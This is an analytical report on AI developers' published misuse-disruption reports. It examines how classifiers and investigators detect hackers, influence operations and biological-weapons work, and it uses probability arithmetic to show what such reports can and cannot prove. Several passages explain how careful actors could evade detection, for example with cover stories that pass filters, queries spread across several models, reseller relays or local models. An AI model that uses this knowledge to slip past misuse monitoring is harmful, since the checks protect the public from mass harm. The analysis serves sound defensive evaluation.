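# What AI Developers' Misuse-Disruption Reports Reveal About Defences Against Catastrophic Misuse

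## What misuse-disruption reports are and what they are asked to prove

A misuse-disruption report (or disruption report) is an AI developer's public account of harmful use that it found on its own service and acted against, usually by banning accounts. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published these reports since February 2024. Google, which makes Gemini, published its first in January 2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed a few months later. Most cases involve hackers, scammers and covert influence operations, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who runs them. Anthropic added cases involving biological research and weapons engineering in September 2026.

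Developers give fairly modest reasons for publishing these reports. They want to help other companies recognise the same people, and Anthropic also cites a responsibility to disclose misuse. But there is little other public evidence on how well developers spot dangerous users, so readers may also look to the reports for evidence that the same companies could stop a rare attempt at mass killing.

### The three series

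OpenAI and Microsoft released the first reports together, in two blog posts on 14 February 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft, OpenAI release new research on state-backed hackers’ use of AI models* (2024). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) named five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used OpenAI's models to translate technical papers, fix code, look up public information and draft text that was probably meant for phishing, which is tricking people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI closed the accounts. It judged that GPT-4 gave such groups only limited help beyond what ordinary public tools offered, and conceded that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Zhang and colleagues,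 2025) described OpenAI as the first AI research lab to publish such reports.

In May 2024 OpenAI reported on propaganda in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), and found that its services had not significantly increased the operations' audiences. It then published round-ups of mixed cases about every four months, up to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) in February 2026. After that the reports got narrower, with three on influence operations alone. In June 2026 OpenAI described two clusters of accounts, probably Chinese, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). In August it described a single Russian cluster in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), and on 8 October one Russian and one Iranian operation in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*.

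Anthropic's series starts with *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which has March in its title but came out on 23 April. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a longer collection, followed in August. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, covers only one Chinese state-sponsored group. Unlike the earlier reports, the June 2026 work was a statistical study of 832 banned accounts, which Anthropic summarised in *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

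The broadest report so far is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). It covers activity Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, covertly copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. If that is right, the public record on the type of misuse that matters most for mass harm was less than three months old in early December 2026.

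Google's reports are slightly different because its threat-intelligence group also studies hackers who don't use Gemini. Its January 2025 analysis and the November update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), cover abuse of Gemini alongside the group's other findings. One malicious program in the update, which Google attributes to Russian state hackers, got its instructions from Qwen, a Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, so Google had no Gemini account to ban. When Google found people abusing Gemini, it disabled their accounts and other assets and passed what it had learned to Google DeepMind, its AI lab, which used it to make the model harder to misuse.

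### From a first signal to a ban

*Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's page about the team that does this work, describes a six-step procedure: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share.

Detection can start inside or outside the company. Anthropic says it finds misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, intelligence partners, and open sources such as press coverage or other firms' research. The main automated tool is the classifier, a filter that scores requests or answers and can flag or block them. In its first report, Anthropic called its intelligence programme a "safety net" for harms that its standard large-scale detection had missed. To find these harms, investigators also used methods that condense large volumes of conversation to reveal patterns of misuse.

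Next, investigators work out what the user was doing and how. In practice, this step overlaps with others. After Anthropic detected the Chinese espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, it spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. Some of the operation presumably continued during that time.

Attribution means working out who is behind the activity, and Anthropic attempts it only where the evidence allows. It labels the groups it tracks "GTG" plus a number, so that it can write about them without knowing their names. OpenAI is sometimes similarly careful. In its October round-up, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), it described Korean-language accounts whose behaviour fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers, but declined to attribute the activity itself.

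The next term is disruption, which appears in the titles of most of OpenAI's reports. Anthropic defined it in the weapons part of its September 2026 report, where it wrote that it had banned every account it could link to the actor and that this shut down the whole operation. A developer can check its own records to confirm that it banned those accounts. The claim that the bans shut down the operation is stronger, because it depends on whether the developer found all the accounts and on what the people behind them do next.

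Strengthening means using the findings to improve defences. After a criminal used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, Anthropic began building a classifier for that type of activity. Sharing means passing findings to governments, other companies and the public, partly through published reports. This sometimes produces results quickly. For example, OpenAI credited an Anthropic report with helping it recognise that an influence operation on Claude came from the same actor as one OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT the year before.

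### What a case study contains and leaves out

OpenAI's October 2025 case studies have four headings: actor, behavior, completions (what the model produced) and impact. Anthropic's public summary of its August 2025 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, is organized by threat, implications and response. Readers of either learn roughly who the people were, what they wanted from the model, and that the company banned them. The company usually also judges uplift, meaning how much more the actor could do with the model than without it. For example, OpenAI concluded that one group of Russian-speaking malware developers got nothing from ChatGPT that they could not have found in public resources.

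The reports also regularly leave out the same kinds of information. Readers rarely see the actual conversations. The prompts and ransom notes that Anthropic published in August 2025 were simulations that its staff wrote after studying the real material. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime* (2025) pointed out that the company had also withheld technical indicators such as the attackers' internet addresses. Anthropic had shared these privately with partners, and by September 2026 it was publishing some such indicators. It withheld far more in the biological cases: the institutions, the countries, and the specific agents and techniques. It had good reasons, since the details could help an imitator and the people concerned are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm. However, outsiders cannot check much of what the reports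 do disclose.

Two other omissions matter more for judging a defence. The first is how the developer discovered the case. The first two case studies in OpenAI's October 2025 report describe in great detail the code the operators wanted, but OpenAI does not explain what first drew its attention to them or how long they had been active by then. The second is what happened outside the developer's service. In three of the four cases in its first report, Anthropic said it had not confirmed any successful real-world use. It could hardly have said more, because a developer sees the conversations on its own service but little of what users do with the answers elsewhere. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the ban prevented an attack, the attack had already worked, or it would have failed anyway.

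### How many cases, and who picks them

Developers rarely publish totals. OpenAI says it disrupted and reported over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's study of cyber misuse covers 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. In biology, Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

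These figures cannot be added up or compared, because OpenAI counts networks and Anthropic counts accounts, and a single operation can run through thousands of accounts. Anthropic tied nearly 5,000 accounts to one pool that the Chinese company Alibaba used for distillation. Each of the three figures also omits some misuse, including some that the company noticed. The 832 accounts are a subset of those Anthropic banned. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, the longer version of the study, that they picked accounts with enough detail on record to classify the attackers' techniques. That rule is sensible for a study of techniques, but it probably favours people who used Claude heavily and so left more records.

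The companies choose their case studies for interest. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had identified to date. In April 2025 it had called the cases in its first report "representative of broader patterns" in its monitoring, although it had selected them because they illustrated new trends clearly. OpenAI presents its cases as illustrations of the types of threat it has disrupted. Its full February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), consists of scams, four covert influence operations and one case labelled "virtual targeting". Neither company claims to have drawn a random sample, and it would be unfair to fault them for not drawing one. The mix of cases in a report is therefore weak evidence of the mix of misuse on the service.

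### Nuisance, catastrophe and the cases in between

How good a defence needs to be depends on what it has to stop. Nuisance-level misuse is frequent abuse that does limited harm each time, such as spam, most scams and most influence operations. Catching a large part of it is useful even if plenty gets through. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass deaths or comparable damage, so even one success is intolerable.

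California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The definition is broader than catastrophic misuse in that it also covers a model escaping its developer's control, which involves no misuse. It is useful here mainly for its scale and its requirement that the harm occur in a single incident. By contrast, Anthropic found a network of dating apps whose AI personas had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Many people were deceived, but the harm to each was small, and missing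 a few hundred cases would not be a disaster.

Many of the published cases fit neither class. The same report describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. That is more serious than a nuisance but far less harmful than a pandemic. State espionage is also hard to classify, since stealing a government's mail can do serious damage without killing anyone. Some of the biological work concerned changes that could make a virus spread more easily, a subject about as close to catastrophe as any. But it was dual-use research, which serves vaccines as well as weapons, and Anthropic does not assert that the scientists meant harm, so the word "deliberate" in the definition may not apply to them. Any argument from the reports to mass harm relies heavily on these in-between cases, because they are the closest published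 examples.

### Two ways to read the record

One reading is that the reports show a working defence. Developers can see what people ask of their models, which police and intelligence services mostly cannot. Anthropic notes that governments, United Nations panels and outside investigators have usually had to reconstruct weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas a model provider can discover the engineering while it is under way. The people described in the reports include state-backed spies with money, training and strong reasons to hide. In one biological case, a classifier blocked a dangerous request, and the block led investigators to a platform serving virologists from regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude. Developers use the findings from each investigation to update their filters. On this reading, a company that can do all this has the staff and tools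 to notice somebody working towards mass harm, and would treat that person as more urgent than any scammer.

The other reading is that the reports mainly show who is easy to catch. They include only people the developer found and then decided to write about. Anthropic observes that openly malicious requests are often a sign of an unsophisticated actor, because a more careful one can get help through exchanges that look beneficial. Scammers and propagandists need to produce a lot of material, which leaves traces. Somebody planning a single act of mass harm might need only a modest number of answers, could spread the questions over several companies' models, and might look just like a legitimate biologist. On this reading, a list of banned hackers, however long, is compatible with a high chance of missing such a person.

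## How much a published success can show

The number of people a company has caught is different from its detection rate, which is the share of actors of a given kind that it finds before they get what they want. US airport security shows that a high count can accompany a low rate. In January 2015 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) boasted that it had stopped an average of six firearms a day in 2014. A few months later ABC News reported that TSA staff had failed 67 of 70 tests in which undercover government testers tried to carry potential weapons through checkpoints. The Washington Times (2015) quoted a senator who said Americans were no longer sure whether six guns a day was "a measure of success or a colossal failure".

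Both figures could be accurate. Six guns a day is the number caught, and the total number of attempts is unknown. The testers knew their total because they made the attempts themselves. Repeating the tests also gave a rough measure of progress, with the failure rate reportedly falling to about 80% by 2017 (Bach, 2017). Such results aren't always public, though. When the US Congress's audit office (GAO) reviewed the TSA's covert testing, it left the results out of the public version of its report, *Aviation Security*, because the TSA considered them classified or sensitive.

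Disruption reports are like the count of six guns a day. Readers can still learn something from them, but only with some arithmetic. The examples below use invented numbers, not estimates of any company's performance.

### What one more case adds

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B. It is the probability of the evidence if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, a reader multiplies their previous odds of A against B by this ratio. A ratio of nine turns even odds into nine to one, and a ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged.

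Suppose a developer catches 80% of careless actors, and either 90% of careful ones (hypothesis A) or only 10% of them (hypothesis B). The developer then publishes a report on forty careless actors it has banned. Those catches would be equally probable under A and B even if there were four hundred of them, so the likelihood ratio is one and the reader learns nothing about how well the developer catches careful actors.

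Suppose the next report describes one careful actor. If only one careful actor tried, the report favours A by nine to one (0.9 divided by 0.1), and a reader who started at even odds should now be 90% confident in A. But if fifty tried, even the poor defence under B would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of catching at least one. A catch was then almost certain under both A and B, so the report hardly favours A.

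| Careful actors who tried (illustrative) | Chance of at least one catch under A | Chance of at least one catch under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 5 | over 0.999 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 50 | over 0.999 | 0.995 | 1.0 |

The published case study could look the same in every row. A complete count would be much more informative, and it might support the opposite conclusion. If fifty careful actors had tried and the developer had caught exactly one, that would be overwhelming evidence for B.

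Companies' choices about what to publish make this worse, and cybersecurity firms have had the same problem for longer. *A tale of two cybers* examines 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018, 629 of them from commercial vendors. The vendors look at only some threats and publish only some of what they find. They favour sophisticated attacks on prominent victims and neglect attacks on activists and charities, who can't afford their products. AI developers have different customers and probably different biases, but they too pick their most notable cases. A company would want to write about catching a careful actor, so readers should expect a few such case studies whenever many careful people have tried. If a long series of reports contained none, that would be mild evidence for B.

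"Careful" also has to describe how well somebody hides from the developer, not how good they are at hacking or whether they work for a government. A state agency that is skilled at breaking into ministries may still do little to hide its chatbot accounts. Anthropic says that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible for a cyber operation, because AI gives individuals abilities that used to require a team. Readers also have to judge carefulness independently of the outcome, because if they assume that anybody who got caught was careless, no case could count in favour of A.

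Trends over time have a similar problem. Guru and colleagues scored the 832 banned accounts for risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think attackers were using the model for more dangerous things, but say better detection may have contributed to the rise. A rise in serious cases could therefore mean the threat is growing, the defence is improving, or both.

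### Why heavy users are easier to catch

The more often someone uses a model, the more chances the developer has to notice them. If each session has the same independent probability p of leading to detection, the probability of detection within n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p were 2%, for example, the same defence would detect a person who needs 200 sessions with probability 0.98 and a person who needs five with probability 0.10.

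Scammers can give a developer millions of chances to detect them. The dating-app network in Anthropic's September 2026 report sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. If each message had even a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the network, the developer would have a 91% chance of noticing it.

The biological cases in the same report vary widely in length. One researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Another user drafted an entire grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Anthropic found both, so short projects can be detected. But the hour-long job came through a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls, hiding who they are. The relay served more than a dozen customers and exchanged tens of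 thousands of messages within days, which gave Anthropic far more activity to notice than that one customer's work. Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk hackers in their data were not always the most prolific, and often looked ordinary in the number and type of techniques they used.

The formula can also overstate the defence's chances. It treats each session as an independent chance to catch misuse, but a filter that can't recognise a certain kind of request will probably miss it every time. Anthropic reported that the dating apps' deception was not visible inside any single exchange, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary companion app. Millions of repetitions may therefore have added very little to the chance of detection by content filters that look at one exchange at a time.

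In a second invented example, half of all actors have a cover story that always gets past the filter, and the filter catches the other half at a rate of 4% per session. The average catch rate is still 2% per session, but after 200 sessions the developer has caught only 50% of the actors instead of 98%, and more sessions won't help. Developers can get around this by looking at an account's whole history, or at links between accounts, instead of judging each exchange separately.

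The more help somebody planning mass harm needs, the more chances a developer has to detect them. Laboratory work often fails, and a person who keeps coming back to ask why an experiment failed might easily need 200 sessions. A trained scientist who wants help with one difficult step might need five. Detection also has to come in time. If each session carries a 2% chance of detection, a person who gets what they need by session 20 has a 67% chance of avoiding detection until then, even if the developer would almost certainly have banned them by session 200.

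### Finding ten people among a billion

A defence also flags harmless people. The number of these false positives depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of users who are dangerous actors.

If ten out of a billion users were planning mass harm, a filter that flagged 99% of the planners and 0.01% of everyone else would flag about ten planners and about 100,000 harmless people. Only about one flag in 10,000 would be correct. A flag would be 9,900 times as likely for a planner as for a harmless user. That likelihood ratio is extremely strong evidence, but it would only raise the odds that a user is a planner from about one to 100 million to about one to 10,000.

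US security agencies ran into the same problem when they used lie detectors to look for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) describes a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies, and a test more accurate than real polygraphs are likely to be. According to CBS News, a test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,606 innocent employees. Setting it to spare more innocent employees would reduce that number to 39, but the test would then catch only two spies.

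The Council then applied the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Between 83% and 98% of those who fail are guilty, compared with 0.5% to 5% in the spy example. The Council found that the base rate made far more difference than the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it. It warned people who think the polygraph works well enough in criminal investigations not to assume that this justifies using it for screening.

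The warning applies to disruption reports too. An investigator who has found one of a hacking group's accounts and is looking for related ones is like the detective, since a good share of the candidates will be guilty. Finding an unknown planner among all of a model's users is more like screening for spies, and a company that is excellent at tracing related accounts may still be unable to do it.

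A system that raises 100,000 false flags could still be useful if human reviewers check every flagged user. Suppose, again for illustration, that the reviewers keep nine of the ten planners on the list and clear 99.9% of the harmless users. That leaves nine planners and about 100 harmless users, few enough for a team to investigate individually. At half an hour per user, the first reviews would take about 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 28 people, which large AI companies could afford.

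The weak assumption is that reviewers can clear 99.9% of harmless users. They could probably do it if those users were novelists or students with odd questions, but it is much harder with virologists, who might ask the same questions as someone planning an attack. Anthropic erred on the side of caution in its biological cases, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. A company can do this in a handful of cases, but if it did the same with every biologist whose intent was unclear, it would ban many people doing useful work. The error rates used here are invented, and the later discussion of safeguards that block requests covers the real error rates of filters.

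Developers can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. Anthropic did this in its 30-day sweep of activity linked to state institutions, which found few enough research efforts to examine one by one. But such a search won't find a lone planner with no link to those institutions.

None of these numbers measure deterrence, which is one possible benefit. The National Research Council pointed out that screening may deter spies even if it catches few of them, especially if they don't know how strict it is. Disruption reports might deter would-be attackers in the same way, and a person who never tries won't appear in any count of bans. But the Council also worried that an imperfect screen could give agencies a false sense of security and lead them to relax their other precautions.

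### Estimating how many actors nobody caught

Two companies could try to estimate how many actors they had both missed by comparing the ones they caught. Ecologists do this with animals, using capture–recapture. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch. If half the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. The Lincoln–Petersen formula estimates the total by multiplying the sizes of the two catches and dividing by the number of animals in both. Epidemiologists use versions of the method for groups that surveys badly undercount, such as problem drug users, as *Problem drug use prevalence estimation revisited* explains.

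Suppose 200 harmful actors use both companies' models. Each company catches half of the 100 who are easy to catch and 2% of the 100 who are hard to catch. On average, each catches 50 easy actors and two hard ones, for a total of 52. About 25 easy actors and 0.04 hard ones are expected to appear on both lists. The formula therefore gives 52 × 52 ÷ 25.04, or about 108, when the true number is 200.

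The formula works well for each group separately. For the easy actors it gives 50 × 50 ÷ 25, or 100, and for the hard ones 2 × 2 ÷ 0.04, which is also 100. Combining the groups makes the estimate too low, because nearly everybody on both lists is easy to catch. The large overlap suggests that each company finds about half of all actors, when it really finds about a quarter. The companies have caught 79 people between them and would conclude that about 29 remain, when in fact 121 do, and 96 of those are the hard ones. If the people planning mass harm are mostly in that group, the estimate leaves most of them out.

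Statisticians know this weakness well. *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists the assumptions behind a two-list estimate, including that everybody has the same chance of being found and that the two lists are independent. Researchers can sometimes correct for unequal chances by measuring what makes some people harder to find. But *Estimation of capture probabilities using generalized estimating equations and mixed effects approaches* cites a proof that, without strong assumptions about how those chances vary, researchers cannot determine the population's size from the data, because populations of very different sizes could produce the same catches.

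AI companies would also violate the independence assumption because they pass each other tips, which improves the defence but makes this estimate less accurate. Suppose there are only the hundred easy actors, and the first company tells the second about 15 of the 25 it alone has caught. The second company's list grows from 50 to 65 and the overlap from 25 to 40. The estimate drops from 100 to about 81, although there are still 100 actors.

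Adding a third list helps less than one might hope. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three sources, because two can't show whether they depend on each other. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) used three lists of problem drug users in England, from treatment, arrest and probation records. The services referred people to one another, so many had been "precaptured", like fish that a scientist takes from the first net and puts straight into the second. Together the lists contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, but their estimates of the full population ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rules for choosing a model favoured 927,000, which experts considered infeasible.

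Comparing lists can still give a useful warning. *A different cup of TI?* compares the technical indicators, such as attackers' internet addresses, that two leading security vendors supply to customers. For 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap was only 2.5% to 4.0%. These figures don't belong in the formula, because the vendors may watch different parts of the internet. But they suggest that a firm can name a group, follow it for years and still see only a small part of what it does.

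### What the absence of a catastrophe shows

Perhaps the best evidence that developers catch people planning mass harm is that no catastrophe has happened. The argument is that if developers regularly missed such people, there would have been one by now. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people have tried.

Medical researchers face the same question when a small study finds no serious side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives an upper bound on the event's probability. If an event has probability π in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − π)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for π gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Any higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no events.

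If five attempts at catastrophe all failed, for example, the upper bound on the success rate would be 45%, so the record would be compatible with nearly half of such attempts succeeding. With 50 failed attempts the bound falls to about 6%, and with 300 to about 1%. With no attempts, the record rules out nothing, because a defence that could not stop anyone would have the same record.

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small study found no harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such studies to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness is less of an issue for catastrophes, since mass deaths are hard to overlook, although people could mistake a deliberately started outbreak for a natural one. The main problem is that the public doesn't know how many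 attempts there have been. An AI company can't simply count attempts among its users if it can't tell people planning attacks from ordinary scientists.

Even a long record of failed attempts would show only that attacks rarely succeed, not that developers were the reason. Building a weapon that kills many people is difficult, and most people who try would probably fail even if no AI company's security team intervened. If each undetected attempt had a 5% chance of working and developers detected nobody, there would still be a 77% chance that five attempts all failed. Past failures are also a weaker guide to the future if models keep improving, because a new model might make the same person much more likely to succeed.

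### How many misses are tolerable

A detection rate that works well against scams can be far too low for mass harm. A hypothetical developer catches 80% of harmful actors of every kind. If scammers make 10,000 attempts a year that would each cost a victim $500, the developer cuts losses from $5 million to $1 million. Raising the detection rate to 90% would save another $500,000.

Suppose the same developer catches eight out of ten planners and faces ten attempts at mass killing over a decade, and that an attempt it misses has a 50% chance of working. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of success overall. Even with that catch rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. The developer can improve its filters after missing a scam, but improving them after a mass killing can't help the people who died.

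To keep the chance of any catastrophe over the decade below 1%, this developer could miss no more than 0.2% of attempts. That standard is very demanding, but it depends on the other obstacles. If a missed attempt had only a 1% chance of working, because materials are hard to get or the police usually step in, the developer could miss 10% and still meet the target. The National Research Council suggested judging personnel security programmes in a similar way, by weighing the number of undetected spies and the damage each could do against the financial cost and the careers lost to false positives. Disagreements about whether AI companies' defences are good enough may really be about how hard it is to make a weapon.

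The formula for zero events also shows how much testing these standards would take. Suppose independent testers pose as planners, and the developer catches every one of them. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of planners, the developer would need 29 catches in a row, and to show that it misses fewer than 0.2%, it would need about 1,500. Real planners might be more careful than the testers, in which case even 1,500 wouldn't be enough. No plausible number of published case studies can establish these limits, because they don't include the cases the developer missed.

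### What would favour each reading

The best evidence would come from dangerous people whom someone other than the developer identified first. If the police arrest a person who used a model while planning an attack, the developer can check whether it had already flagged the account. The arrest wouldn't depend on the developer's detection, so a hit or a miss would be informative in a way that a ban is not. In the first example above, finding that the developer had flagged a careful planner would favour the good defence by nine to one, and a miss would favour the poor one by the same ratio. Planted tests have the same advantage, and the testers can choose to imitate quiet users with a plausible reason to ask.

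Published cases could be evidence of a working defence if they involved careful people who used the model only briefly, and if the developer found them early and without a tip. They would be stronger evidence if the developer also said how many similar people it had found too late. A case first flagged by a routine filter is better evidence than one found by luck, because the filter will also be there for the next person planning misuse.

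The reports may mainly show who is easy to catch. This view would gain support if most discoveries depended on openly malicious requests, high volume, accounts already linked to known groups, or warnings from outside. It would also gain support if developers often found serious actors only after months of activity, or if outsiders kept exposing users the developers had missed.

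## How influence operators and scammers were found

In 2026 OpenAI described influence operations and scams in enough detail to test the suspicion that developers mainly catch people who are easy to catch. Some of the people involved had large budgets and went to great lengths to deceive the public. The relevant questions are how OpenAI noticed them and whether it would notice somebody planning mass harm in the same way.

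A case study usually lists many clues, but investigators may have noticed most of them only after they began examining the account. OpenAI might mention that a user connected from Russia, for example, without saying whether this prompted the inquiry or was discovered weeks later. The middle column of the table therefore gives only what OpenAI or press coverage states about how an inquiry began. The right-hand column lists clues that could have given the actor away, though it is an inference that any of them did.

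| Case (2026) | What started the inquiry | Clues that could have given the actor away |
|---|---|---|
| "No Bell": articles about Africa, Russia (February) | A partner's tip, from Meta | Own words: a manager's instructions, pasted into prompts |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (August) | AI-generated social media posts; **not stated** what drew attention to them | Access from a barred country; own words: requests to hide signs of being Russian |
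| "Cyber special operations", China (February) | **Not stated** | Own words: a planning request and status reports; a link to a network exposed earlier |
| "Silver Lining Playbook": approaches to US officials, China (February) | **Not stated** | Hidden location; activity during Chinese office hours |
| "Date Bait": romance scam, Cambodia (February) | **Not stated** | Own words: "scammer" as an occupation; volume |
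| "False Witness": fake law firms, Cambodia (February) | **Not stated** | Own words: drafts written as fake lawyers; public warnings |
| "Dark Clark": front think tank, Russia (October) | **Not stated** in the press coverage | Own words: reports to a superior; access from a barred country |
| "Bogus Bylines": fake journalists, Iran (October) | **Not stated** in the press coverage | Own words: internal reports; hidden location; batches of comments |

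"No Bell" is the only case where it is clear what prompted the investigation. OpenAI began it after a lead from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and could see the fake African news pages that carried the material. In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI said it started by looking into AI-generated social media posts, but did not say whether a filter, an analyst or another company had noticed them.

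OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, since an operator who knew what had exposed the last operation could avoid the same mistake. But readers can't tell whether OpenAI found most of these cases with routine filters or needed tips from outside. None of the eight published accounts credits an automated flag with the discovery, though filters could still have helped find several of the operations.

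Some other cases involve links to earlier bans. OpenAI titled one chapter of its June 2025 round-up "Recidivist Influence Activity", and OpenAI (2025) described the return of a Russian operation it had exposed the year before. Such links can be weak. In a case called "Tech and Tariffs", OpenAI noticed an overlap with an operation from an earlier report but judged it too weak to prove a connection.

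### The "cyber special operations" reports

In February OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, who had criticised China's human rights record in Inner Mongolia. The plan included mass negative comments, complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents, and posts stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

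In other status reports, the user described a much larger effort, calling it "cyber special operations". The user claimed in one report that 300 people worked on influence operations in their province alone. The reports mentioned over 100 tactics for silencing critics of the Chinese government. According to the user, operators had spread a fake obituary of one dissident, posed as US immigration officials to warn another, and forged papers from an American county court to get a social media account removed.

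OpenAI could check some of these claims against public evidence. It found the Takaichi campaign's unusual hashtag on several platforms, but hardly anybody had seen it, and the most-watched YouTube video had four views. It also found the fake obituary and a website of dissidents' personal details, which it had linked in 2024 to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda network. It could not confirm the claims about offline harassment. The material it found online did not appear to come from its models, and the user's reports described using Chinese open-weight models. Because the parameters of such models are public, anyone can run them without the developer seeing it.

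One person's editing requests therefore exposed an operation with at least hundreds of staff. This success supports the argument that AI companies can see things that police and intelligence services mostly can't. But it depended on an official giving confidential reports to a foreign company. OpenAI would not have seen an equally large operation whose staff wrote their own reports or used a local model.

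The dates also show that the user wasn't banned immediately after the refusal, because the account was still working about two weeks later. OpenAI doesn't say why. The refusal may not have alerted investigators, or they may already have been watching and let the user continue. The refusal also didn't stop the campaign, which apparently went ahead with other tools. If the user hadn't returned to ChatGPT, OpenAI would have seen a plan but no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

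### A false institute and a front think tank

The International Burke Institute presents itself as an expert community based in Israel. In August OpenAI reported that users very likely based in Russia were promoting it with posts written by ChatGPT. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the users connected through VPNs, which disguised their location. They also told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic hints that they were Russian.

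The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article called a German governing coalition the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", the coalition's usual nickname, and OpenAI took this as a sign of machine translation from a Slavic language.

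The operators used ChatGPT for the promotional posts, the least important part of the work, and this led OpenAI to the rest. OpenAI's models had not written the articles or the reports on the site. A small amount of AI use can therefore expose a large operation if it points to something public that investigators can examine.

Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta disrupted related activity on its own platforms after reviewing information from OpenAI. The website was still online and publishing. The institute disputed the newspaper Le Monde's reporting on OpenAI's findings, but did not address a statement by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, that it was not a partner. Brandt, who formerly directed the US government's centre on foreign influence, wants AI companies to publish such reports regularly, as social media companies already do.

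Six weeks later OpenAI exposed another front organisation. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI called "Dark Clark" the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted. Russian operators had invented a woman named Mia Clark and used her to run the Social Research Center in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre described itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. Its local employees produced much of its published work, apparently unaware that they were working for Russians.

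The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to make campaign material, although they wrote some fake leaked documents and audio scripts. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre because the reports, as Johnson notes, discussed wages, hiring and firing.

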